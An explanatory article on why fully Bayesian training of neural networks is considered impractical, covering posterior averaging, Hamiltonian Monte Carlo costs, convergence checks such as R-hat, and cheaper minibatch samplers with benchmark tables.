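# Why fully Bayesian training of neural networks is often judged impractical

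## What fully Bayesian training of a neural network is

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as probabilities for the labels "cat" and "dog". Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. Fully Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over all possible settings. The network's prediction is then an average of the outputs from all these settings, in which settings that fit the data better count for more. The idea dates from the early 1990s and still has a following, but few people train networks this way.

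### Ordinary training finds a peak

Ordinary training changes a network's weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training data. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, added up over the training examples. An example adds 0.105 to the loss if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Most developers add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This discourages large weights, which helps against overfitting, where a flexible model fits chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones.

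Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, which consist of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The loss is then

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ is the probability the network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y_i$ on input $x_i$, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

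Both terms have a reading in probability theory. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability the model gives to the observed labels for a fixed setting of the weights. If the examples are independent of one another once the weights are fixed, the likelihood is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is their summed logarithms, and the cross-entropy term equals $-\log p(D \mid w)$ exactly. As for the penalty, suppose that before seeing any data we assign every weight a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. This is a prior, $p(w)$. A Gaussian density falls off as $\exp(-\lambda w^2/2)$, so minus the logarithm of the prior is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ plus a constant. Put together,

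$$L(w) = -\log\big[\,p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,\big] + \text{constant}$$

Minimising cross-entropy with weight decay therefore maximises the likelihood times the prior. By Bayes' rule, that product is proportional to the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, so ordinary training moves the weights to the posterior's peak, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) describes the same correspondence. It also holds for regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity, where squared error replaces cross-entropy and corresponds to Gaussian noise in the outcome.

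In practice the match is a little looser. The algorithm usually ends at a local peak, which may not be the highest. Most software also averages the loss over the examples, whereas the formula above sums it, so a weight-decay setting of $\lambda'$ in the software corresponds to a prior variance of $1/(n\lambda')$.

The peak of the posterior is a point estimate. It gives a single setting of the weights and doesn't show how many other settings would have done nearly as well. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, therefore calls the procedure "not at all Bayesian" even though it involves a prior and a posterior.

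### The whole posterior

Bayes' rule for the weights reads

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The left side is the posterior, and the numerator is the likelihood times the prior. The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence, is the probability of the observed labels averaged over every setting of the weights that the prior allows. Dividing by it makes the posterior total one. Ordinary training can ignore the evidence because it is the same for all weights, so it doesn't affect which weights maximize the posterior.

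To predict the output $y^*$ for a new input $x^*$, the Bayesian method averages over the posterior:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Inside the integral, $p(y^* \mid x^*, w)$ is the prediction of a single network with weights $w$, and $p(w \mid D)$ is the posterior probability density of those weights. The integral is the posterior predictive distribution, also called the Bayesian model average.

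A small example shows what the average does. Suppose the weights have only three possible settings, which give networks A, B and C, each with prior probability 1/3. The training data have probability 0.08 under A, 0.06 under B and 0.01 under C. Each network then assigns a probability that a new image shows a cat.

| Network | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of "cat" | Contribution to the average |
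|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.0267 | 0.533 | 0.9 | 0.480 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.0200 | 0.400 | 0.2 | 0.080 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.067 | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.0500 | 1.000 | | 0.593 |

The evidence is 0.05, the sum of the fourth column, and each posterior is that network's entry divided by 0.05. Ordinary training would select A and predict a 90% chance of a cat. The posterior-weighted average is only 59%, because A, though the best of the three, is only slightly more likely than not to be the right network, and B, which explains the data almost as well, gives a cat less than a 50% chance.

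### Why the sum is out of reach

With three networks, the evidence is a sum of three terms. A network with a million weights is small by current standards, but even if each weight could take only two values, there would be $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with about 301,000 digits. Computing the evidence would take one pass through the entire training set for each setting. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over a million dimensions.

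With a linear model, Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the denominator $p(D)$ can be calculated exactly, and the posterior is itself Gaussian. The layers of a neural network are not linear, and a tutorial by the research group RBC Borealis explains that this leaves no closed formula for the denominator or the posterior. Even if the posterior were Gaussian, describing it for a million weights, with all the correlations between them, would mean storing about 500 billion numbers. Knowing the exact value of $p(D)$ would not solve the problem either, because, as *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out, the prediction formula needs an equally infeasible integral over the weights.

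What remains is to approximate, and one route relies on the fact that $p(D)$ cancels whenever one compares two settings. Network A is 0.08/0.06, or 1.33, times as probable as network B whatever the evidence may be. Sampling methods, among them Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which proposes new weights by simulating a particle moving over the posterior, need only such ratios to draw settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior. The integral then becomes an ordinary average over $S$ networks:

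$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_s)$$

Fully Bayesian training of a network of any size usually means approximating the posterior with samples from it. The approximation is good if there are enough samples and they come from all the parts of the posterior that matter, but both conditions are hard to meet.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The average of 59% mostly reflects doubt about which network is right, because A, B and C give the image different probabilities. If all three had given it 0.59, the average would instead reflect that the picture is hard to read, perhaps because it is blurred.

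Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where every reading has some error and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, which more data could reduce. The notes give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats and would be helped by more pictures of them.

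The standard way to measure this uncertainty is with entropy, which describes how spread out a probability distribution is. It is 1 bit for an even yes-or-no question and 0 for a certainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. In the cat example, the total is 0.975 bits, of which 0.606 are aleatoric and 0.369 epistemic. If all three networks had given 0.59, the epistemic part would be zero. It is always zero for a point estimate, which uses only one network.

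Reducing epistemic uncertainty may require a different kind of data, not just more of the same. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two types of input. All the training examples are of one type, and their labels are fair coin flips. For the other type, a hidden bit fixes the label, and the training examples carry no information about that bit. The uncertainty about a new input of the unseen type is entirely epistemic by the entropy measure. A billion more examples of the familiar type would not reduce it, but one labelled example of the unseen type would remove it. Even a perfect posterior over a network's weights can therefore only represent this uncertainty, if the model allows for it, and cannot reduce it.

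### How to score a probability

Calibration, one of two measures used in nearly every experiment on this subject, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated classifier gives images a 90% chance of being cats, about nine in ten of them are cats. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the overall share of cats is perfectly calibrated.

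The log predictive density is a stricter measure. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to outcomes it had not seen in training, and higher is better. If the image in the example does show a cat, network A scores −0.105 and the Bayesian average of the three networks scores −0.522. If it does not, A scores −2.303 and the average scores −0.900. A therefore does modestly better when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. If 59% of images like this one are cats, A would score about −1.00 over many of them and the Bayesian average about −0.68. But that result depends on the 59% being correct, which the rules of probability guarantee only if the prior and the likelihood describe the world correctly.

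### The 1990s, and what proponents expect

MacKay was one of the two main originators of Bayesian training of neural networks. His *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) presented a method that gives error bars on the weights and outputs, and a principled way to set the amount of weight decay and compare network designs. The method approximated the posterior by a Gaussian centred on one of its peaks.

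Radford Neal, then a student at Toronto, wanted to avoid a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. His *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* used HMC, then called hybrid Monte Carlo, on a small problem of MacKay's: predicting the position of a robot arm from two joint angles, with 200 noisy training cases. The network had 16 hidden units and 82 weights. Conventional training without weight decay overfitted, and its error on fresh cases fell and then rose. Averaging 250 networks from the later part of an HMC run gave a squared error of 0.00559 on fresh cases, of which noise in the data accounts for about 0.005. This was slightly better than any of the conventional runs, even though Neal had helped some of them by using weight-decay settings found by the Bayesian runs. The HMC networks' predictions also differed more from one another on inputs outside the region of the training data.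 Each run took 500,000 passes through the training data and about four hours on a computer of the time.

Proponents still hope for much the same benefits. They expect better calibrated predictions than those of ordinary training, which Wilson describes as overconfident because it uses only one setting of the weights. They expect the averaged prediction to become less certain on inputs unlike the training data, where networks that fit the data equally well can disagree. They also expect less overfitting. In the talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) held that overfitting should not be a problem regardless of the amount of data, provided the model and the prior are set up correctly and the computation is feasible.

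Neal recognized two major difficulties with fully Bayesian training early. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), states that a prior over weights has no obvious relation to anything we know beforehand, and that integrating over the posterior is "computationally very demanding".

Critics today raise three objections. The first is that finding the posterior of a network large enough to be useful takes far more computation than the benefit justifies. The second is that uncertainty about weights is a poor guide to uncertainty about outputs, since very different weights can compute the same function. The third is that commonly used likelihoods misdescribe how the data arose, so even an exact posterior would be based on the wrong model.

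## What it costs to sample the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Sampling suits an integral over many weights because the accuracy of an average depends on the number of independent samples, not directly on the number of weights. Suppose the probability that an image shows a cat varies across networks in the posterior with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of 100 independent samples will then be off by about $0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$, however many weights each network has.

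Posterior samples are hard to get. Drawing weights from the prior is easy, but on a task with ten classes and 50,000 training examples, a network with random weights gives the observed labels a probability of roughly $10^{-50{,}000}$, and no feasible number of draws would produce one that fits the data. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of methods that includes HMC, instead builds a chain of weight settings, each generated from the one before. The oldest version, the Metropolis method, proposes a small random change to the weights and computes the ratio of the posterior density at the new setting to the density at the old one. If the ratio is above one, the chain moves to the new setting. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, the old setting is counted again.

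Networks A and B from the earlier example, with likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.06, show why this works. A proposal to move from A to B is accepted with probability 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, while a proposal to move from B to A is always accepted. If both proposals are equally likely to come up, the chain in the long run spends four steps at A for every three at B, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

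Random changes explore slowly because they have no consistent direction. After $n$ steps, a random walk has typically moved a distance proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as many steps. HMC uses the slope of the posterior to travel a long way in one direction before it proposes a new setting of the weights.

### How HMC proposes new weights

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the method to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the current setting of the weights, $w$. The height of the surface is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, which is the ordinary training loss $L(w)$ plus a constant, so low ground is where networks fit well. The puck also has a momentum $p$, with one component for each weight, and its total energy is

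$$H(w,p) = L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p \rVert^2$$

One round of HMC has three stages.

1. Draw a new momentum at random, each component from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one.
2. Simulate the puck's motion in a series of short "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each step changes the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:

$$p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla L(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla L(w)$$

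3. Compare the total energy at the end point $(w^*, p^*)$ with the energy at the start, and accept $w^*$ as the next sample with probability

$$\min\big[1,\ \exp\big(H(w,p) - H(w^*,p^*)\big)\big]$$

If the test fails, the chain stays at $w$ for another round, as in the Metropolis method.

A frictionless puck keeps its total energy constant, so if the simulation were perfect, the test would accept every proposal, however far the puck had travelled. Simulating in finite steps introduces errors, and the test corrects for them. In one of Neal's two-variable examples the energy rises by 0.41 over the path, so the chance of acceptance is $\exp(-0.41)$, or about 0.66. Each round also needs fresh momentum, because with a fixed amount of energy the puck could never climb higher than that energy allows, and it would miss settings that fit somewhat worse but still belong to the posterior.

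Most of the computation goes into $\nabla L(w)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Each leapfrog step needs about one new gradient, because its second half-step uses the same gradient as the first half-step of the next. The loss is a sum over all the training examples, so computing its gradient takes a pass through the whole training set. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from small batches, often of a hundred or so examples, and updates the weights hundreds of times in each epoch. HMC takes one leapfrog step with the same amount of computation. Estimating its gradients from batches would add noise to the simulated motion, and the acceptance test would still need the loss on all the data.

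### Why the steps are short and the paths long

A posterior over weights is usually narrow in some directions, where a small change ruins the fit, and wide in others, where the data hardly constrain the weights. The narrow directions limit the step size $\varepsilon$. For a Gaussian posterior, Neal shows that the simulation becomes unstable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds twice the standard deviation in the narrowest direction. The energy error then grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the test rejects almost every proposal. The wide directions determine how far the simulation must travel to reach a setting that is nearly independent of the last one. The number of steps, and so of gradient evaluations, therefore grows with the ratio of the posterior's width in the widest direction to its width in the narrowest.

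The computation HMC needs grows with the ratio of the posterior's widest scale to its narrowest. Neal demonstrates this with 100 independent Gaussian variables whose standard deviations run from 0.01 to 1.00. The narrowest variable forces a step size of about 0.013, and crossing the widest one takes 150 steps. HMC rejected 13% of its proposals. For the same computing time, its estimates of most of the variables' means had about a tenth of the error of a Metropolis random walk. In neural networks the ratio is much larger, so each proposal needs many more steps.

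Taking bigger steps doesn't avoid the cost, because the sampler then rejects more proposals. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted proposals fell from 72% to 12.5% as the step size grew. At 12.5%, seven out of eight simulated paths are rejected and add no new sample. A theoretical rule of thumb is to aim for an acceptance rate of about 65%, though *HMC: avoiding rejections by not using leapfrog* (2019) warns that this holds exactly only for a restricted kind of distribution. A much higher rate wastes computation, because the steps are shorter than they need to be. Neal also points out that a step size that works in one region of the posterior may be unstable in another. The chain may then never visit the second region, and the samples won't show that it exists.

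HMC's step size and path length are hard to tune by hand, even for small networks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran samplers on six standard regression datasets, using networks with at most seven layers and 64 units per layer. HMC with both settings fixed produced chains that predicted better than a linear model in only 1% of the experiments. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets both automatically, did far better but became less reliable as the networks grew.

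The cost also depends on the activation function, which is applied inside each unit of the network. Many networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. The leapfrog method assumes a smooth surface, where the error of a single step shrinks with the cube of the step size. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) proves that with ReLU the error can shrink only in proportion to the step size, which means more rejections or much shorter steps. Izmailov and colleagues avoided this problem by using a smooth activation.

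### Sixty-one million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues used ResNet-20 for their main experiment, a 20-layer image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. The data were CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They ran the computation on 512 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for machine learning. They did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, because the copies make it unclear what the likelihood is.

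They chose the path length by reasoning from a Gaussian. A puck on a Gaussian surface with standard deviation $\sigma$ swings back and forth with a quarter-cycle of $\pi\sigma/2$ in simulated time. After a quarter-cycle, its position depends only on its random initial momentum, not on where it started. Their prior gave each weight a variance of 1/5, or a standard deviation of 0.447, so a quarter-cycle lasts 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps.

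They ran three chains from different starting points. In each they discarded the first 50 samples as burn-in, the period in which a chain is still finding its way from its starting point to the posterior, and kept the next 240. The total is

$$70{,}248 \times (50 + 240) \times 3 \approx 61 \text{ million}$$

gradients over the full training set. Each is equivalent to an epoch, and the network they trained in the ordinary way for comparison took 500 epochs. The sampling therefore cost about 120,000 ordinary training runs, and each single sample cost about 140. One sample took around an hour on the TPUs, so all 870 would take about 36 days if the chains ran one after another. Counted in gradients for single examples, the CIFAR-10 experiment did about 30,000 times as much work as one of Neal's robot-arm runs in the 1990s.

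What the researchers got for this was a better classifier.

| Method | Passes through the training set | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 500 | 83.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% |
| HMC, average of 720 networks | 61 million | 89.6% |

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts, with their predictions averaged. The 50-member ensemble achieved 5.1 of the 6.2 percentage points that HMC gained over the single network, with about 1/2,400 of the computation. The remaining 1.1 points are a real gain, about 110 more test images classified correctly, but they took most of the computation. HMC also needs more computation after training, because every prediction requires running 720 networks. The single network's 83.4% accuracy understates what ordinary training can achieve, since data augmentation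 usually adds several points for a network like this one.

Izmailov and colleagues found that one long chain represents the posterior about as well as several shorter ones, so running a single chain can save computation. A single chain of 290 samples would still have taken 20 million passes over the data, as many as 40,000 ordinary training runs. The comparison would be worse for large language models, which developers typically train on most of their data only about once. At the same number of steps per sample, drawing one sample would take as much computation as about 70,000 training runs.

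The researchers judge HMC impractical for most uses and offer their samples as a reference for checking methods that need less computing. They include Wilson, whose case for Bayesian deep learning appeared in the previous section. Another co-author, Matthew Hoffman, called the work a "science experiment" in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan. He wrote that anyone who just wanted good results on the same data could get them with far less computing, though HMC might be worth considering for some small datasets.

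### Whether the chains reached the posterior

A chain's samples are correct only in the long run, and how long that takes depends on the posterior. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to expect it to take very long for a neural network. Existing samplers scale badly with both the number of weights and the amount of data. Because the layers are nested, the best values of the weights in one layer depend on those in the others, and samplers handle such correlations poorly. Nobody has much prior knowledge about individual weights, so the prior does little to narrow the search. Many different settings of the weights also produce the same function, which splits the posterior into separate peaks. In the paper's tests, convergence was difficult in the time allowed even for a network with fewer than a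 hundred weights.

Researchers usually check convergence by comparing chains. If several chains from different starting points have all explored the whole posterior, their samples should look alike. The standard measure is $\hat R$ (pronounced "R-hat"), and *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of HMC, sets out its construction. Take one quantity, such as a single weight or the predicted probability of "cat" for one image. Let $W$ be its variance within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let $S^2$ be the variance of the chains' averages. For $M$ long chains,

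$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{W + S^2 + S^2/M}{W}}$$

If the chains have nearly the same mean, $S^2$ is close to zero and $\hat R$ is close to 1. If three chains each have a variance of 1 but have means of −2, 0 and 2, $S^2$ is 4 and $\hat R$ is about 2.5, because each chain has sampled only its own part of the range.

Izmailov and colleagues counted an $\hat R$ below 1.1 as a pass. By the formula, with three chains, that allows the chains' averages to differ by about 0.4 of the standard deviation within a chain. About 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 test images passed, as did 98% in a second experiment that classified film reviews. Most of the weights also had a low $\hat R$, but some had a very high one, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. Contributors to the Stan discussion added that statisticians now often ask for an $\hat R$ below 1.01, which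 by the same formula allows a difference of only about 0.12 standard deviations. Many more of the predictions might fail that test.

Some critics of the experiment point to the bad values for the weights. They argue that because the posterior is a distribution over weights, chains that don't mix in weight space haven't sampled it, however well their predictions match. They think this explains why the Bayesian average generalized worse than ordinary training. If Bayes' rule is the best way to learn from data, they argue, a correct sample from the posterior should not generalize worse than an ordinary training run, so the sample must be wrong.

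Behind this is an argument about volume from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. A function that many settings produce takes up more room in weight space than one that needs finely tuned weights, and the posterior favours it in proportion. With $n$ training examples, the posterior probability of a region is roughly proportional to

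$$e^{-n\ell}\, n^{-\lambda}$$

where $\ell$ is the lowest average loss in the region and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the room runs out as the loss approaches that minimum. Flat, roomy regions have a small $\lambda$. Take two regions that fit 50,000 images equally well, one with a $\lambda$ of 100 and the other with 101. The first should have about 50,000 times the posterior probability. On this view the simpler functions, which generalize better, are the ones in the roomy regions, and a sampler that gives cramped regions too much weight will predict worse than the true posterior.

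However, the premise doesn't fit the results, because the Bayesian average was more accurate on ordinary test images, by 6.2 points over a single network and 1.1 over the ensemble. It did worse than ordinary training only on test images that had been deliberately corrupted, for instance with noise or blur, and there are explanations for this that would also apply to an exact posterior.

It is also doubtful that the chains hop quickly between regions and spend too long in the small ones, as the objection proposes. HMC's acceptance test guarantees that a chain that moves freely between regions will, over time, visit each in proportion to its posterior probability. Chains that moved freely would also have had low $\hat R$ values for the weights, so the evidence points to too little movement. If each chain stays near where it started, each region's share of the average depends on the starting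 points rather than the regions' volumes. The sample would still be wrong, so the objection holds in this modified form even if the proposed mechanism is wrong.

Defenders of the experiment reply that weight-space checks mean little for neural networks. The units in a hidden layer can swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function. A layer of 16 units has $16!$ such orderings, or about 21 trillion. With the tanh activation, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the count by $2^{16}$. Sommer and colleagues cite more than $10^{200}$ equivalent peaks even for small networks. Two chains at different equivalent peaks would have very different weights, and so a terrible $\hat R$, while making identical predictions. All these copies have the same volume, so a chain can sample only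 one of them without affecting the predictions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) offers some support from small regression problems. Its samplers had reasonable diagnostics for the outputs and weaker ones for the weights, and adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics made no appreciable difference to the predictions.

Chains can fail the weight check harmlessly for this reason, but that doesn't establish that these chains did. As Hoffman noted in the Stan discussion, if reordering the units were the only obstacle, the predictions should have passed on all images, not just almost all. Hoffman also pointed out that the weights could easily pass the check without the chains having found any new function. Shuffling the units at random between samples is a legitimate MCMC move, and it would make the weights look well mixed.

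Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, found firmer evidence of a problem by reanalyzing the released samples and comparing only the chains' predictions, which reordering doesn't affect. All three chains chose the same label for 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% of images with some kinds of corruption. To see how much of the disagreement came from having only 240 samples per chain, they made artificial chains by resampling the first one, and these agreed more than 94% of the time on all the data. The real chains therefore differ by more than sampling noise, because each has explored a somewhat different set of functions, and a fourth chain would probably add more.

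Sommer and colleagues interpret such disagreements differently. They found large differences between chains in networks whose predictions were well calibrated, and they argue that a convergence check shouldn't penalize chains for finding different functions, since covering several regions is what makes the average useful. They propose checking whether each chain's log predictive density on held-out data has levelled off. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop, but it can't show whether the regions have the right weights relative to one another, which is what the volume argument is about, or whether all the chains have missed a region.

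It is unknown how close the most compute-intensive posterior sample of its time came to the true posterior. Hoffman was still unsure that anyone, including the team, had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network. The direct way to find out is to run the chains until they cross between regions many times, but nobody knows how many more millions of epochs that would take.

Samples from chains that have converged poorly can still be useful. Papamarkou and colleagues averaged the predictions of chains that had clearly not converged, on small classification problems, and got highly accurate results. They conclude that accurate predictions are a realistic goal for MCMC in neural networks, and an exact posterior much less so. But accepting this means giving up the main argument for using so much computation on HMC, which was that it alone delivers the distribution that Bayes'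 rule prescribes. The case for the 720 networks then depends on how well they predict compared with other methods given the same amount of computation.

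## Cheaper approximations to the full posterior

When HMC takes too much compute, researchers can approximate the distribution over all the weights in two ways. They can run the sampler with gradients from small batches, as in ordinary training, or fit a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. Both methods introduce errors, which researchers can calculate exactly for small models.

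### Sampling with small batches

Ordinary training needs only one extra term to become a sampler. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed drawing a batch of $B$ examples at each step and updating the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\widehat{\nabla L}(w) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi, \qquad \widehat{\nabla L}(w) = -\frac{n}{B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w) + \lambda w$$

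Here $\varepsilon$ sets the step size, $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance one for each weight, and the factor $n/B$ scales the batch up to the size of the full training set. Without the noise, this is plain gradient descent, and the weights settle near a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps moving them away from the peak. If the steps are very small, the weights eventually visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

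Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is HMC with paths one step long, a minibatch gradient instead of the full gradient, and no accept-or-reject test. One leapfrog step of size $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, starting from a fresh random momentum $\xi$, changes the weights by exactly the amount above if the gradient is computed from all the data.

Each omission biases the samples, and a single weight shows by how much. Suppose its posterior is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $V$ be the variance that batch sampling adds to the gradient. Once the chain has settled, its samples have variance

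$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{1+\varepsilon V/4}{1-\varepsilon/(4\sigma^2)}$$

The numerator contains the error from batch noise, and the denominator contains the error from the missing test. Both errors make the samples too spread out, and both vanish as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. If the model describes the data well, $\varepsilon V/4$ is about $n/B$ times as large as $\varepsilon/(4\sigma^2)$, which is a factor of 500 for batches of 100 from 50,000 examples. A step size that inflates the variance by 0.1% through the missing test then inflates it by 50% through batch noise.

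Smaller steps reduce the bias but slow the chain down. With the step size just described, the chain's position in this direction becomes nearly independent of where it started after about 500 steps, or one epoch. In a direction 100 times as wide, the chain moves by a random walk and needs $100^2$ times as long, about 10,000 epochs. Welling and Teh shrank the steps gradually, which removes the bias in the long run but slows the chain further and further.

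Adding momentum helps with the slow random walk. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, let a velocity $v$ carry over from one step to the next:

$$v \leftarrow (1-a)\,v - \eta\,\widehat{\nabla L}(w) + \sqrt{2a\eta}\;\xi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

The friction $a$ counteracts the energy that batch noise keeps adding to the moving particle. Without it, the particle would drift off to weights that fit badly. Friction also makes the particle lose its momentum sooner, so strong friction brings back much of the random walk. Later versions of this sampler (SGHMC) adjust the step size for each weight separately, or raise and lower it in cycles, with large steps to reach new regions and small ones to collect samples.

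In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, the SGLD chain ran for 10,000 epochs, about one six-thousandth of the HMC computation. Its 900 samples reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for HMC. That is a strong result for a biased sampler, although 10,000 epochs is still as much computation as 20 ordinary training runs.

### Starting from trained networks

A Markov chain that begins at random weights spends much of its time finding weights that fit the data at all, which ordinary training does well. Bayesian deep ensembles therefore train several networks separately, start a short chain from each to explore nearby weights, and average the predictions of all the samples.

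Because short chains do not cross between regions, each region's share of the average depends on where the networks happen to land in training, and nothing in the procedure corrects it. The same doubt applies to the HMC chains that explored different functions, and warm starts make it a permanent feature of the method.

Several recent versions use microcanonical Langevin dynamics for the chains. Where HMC relies on fresh momentum to change the particle's energy, the microcanonical method uses a different formula for the energy, chosen so that a particle with one fixed energy still visits the weights with the right frequencies. Only the direction of travel, a vector $u$ of length one, ever changes:

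$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I-uu^\top)\Big[\tfrac{1}{d-1}\nabla\log p(w\mid D)\,dt + \eta\,dW\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights and $dW$ is random noise of strength $\eta$. The gradient steers the particle towards weights with higher posterior probability, and the noise changes its direction at random. The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes any push along the direction of travel, so the speed stays constant.

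Microcanonical Langevin dynamics samples from the correct distribution however strongly noise randomly turns its path, as long as the noise is equally strong in every direction. The noise from small batches might therefore do no harm, and might even replace the artificial noise. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* On a ten-dimensional Gaussian, their measure of bias rose from 0.003 with equal noise in all directions to 0.502 with unequal, correlated noise, which is more like what real batches produce. SGLD scored 0.189 with the unequal noise. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced the microcanonical sampler's bias to 0.055. The rescaling treats weights one at a time, so it leaves correlated noise partly uncorrected.

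A second problem was that the simulated path became unstable in large networks. The researchers' sampler, pSMILE, tracks the change in energy at each step, which would be zero in a perfect simulation. If a change is larger than about 98% of those expected from recent steps, the sampler returns to the previous weights and sets the momentum to zero. This safeguard replaces the accept-or-reject test and takes little computation, but it does not guarantee correct samples. When the researchers switched it off in a variant of the sampler, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

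### Whether sampling now costs about as much as training

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that sampling is no longer too slow. Once each chain has a good starting point, they write, sampling takes about as long as the training that produced that point, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. They also argue that leaving out the accept-or-reject test matters little, because in a large network the test rejects almost every proposal, and having too few samples does more damage than simulation error. The one-weight formula above supports their view of the test, but it also suggests that batch noise is the error to worry about.

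The evidence includes two image classifiers from the pSMILE experiments, a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and a vision transformer with 22 million. The ensembles have eight members for the ResNet-18 and four for the transformer, and each sampler runs as many chains as the corresponding ensemble has members.

| Network and data | Method | Log predictive density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% |
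| | SGLD with cyclical steps | −0.258 | 91.40% |
| | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.04% |
| | pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.35% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.88% |
| | SGLD with cyclical steps | −0.782 | 76.38% |
| | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.78% |
| | pSMILE | −0.771 | 77.32% |

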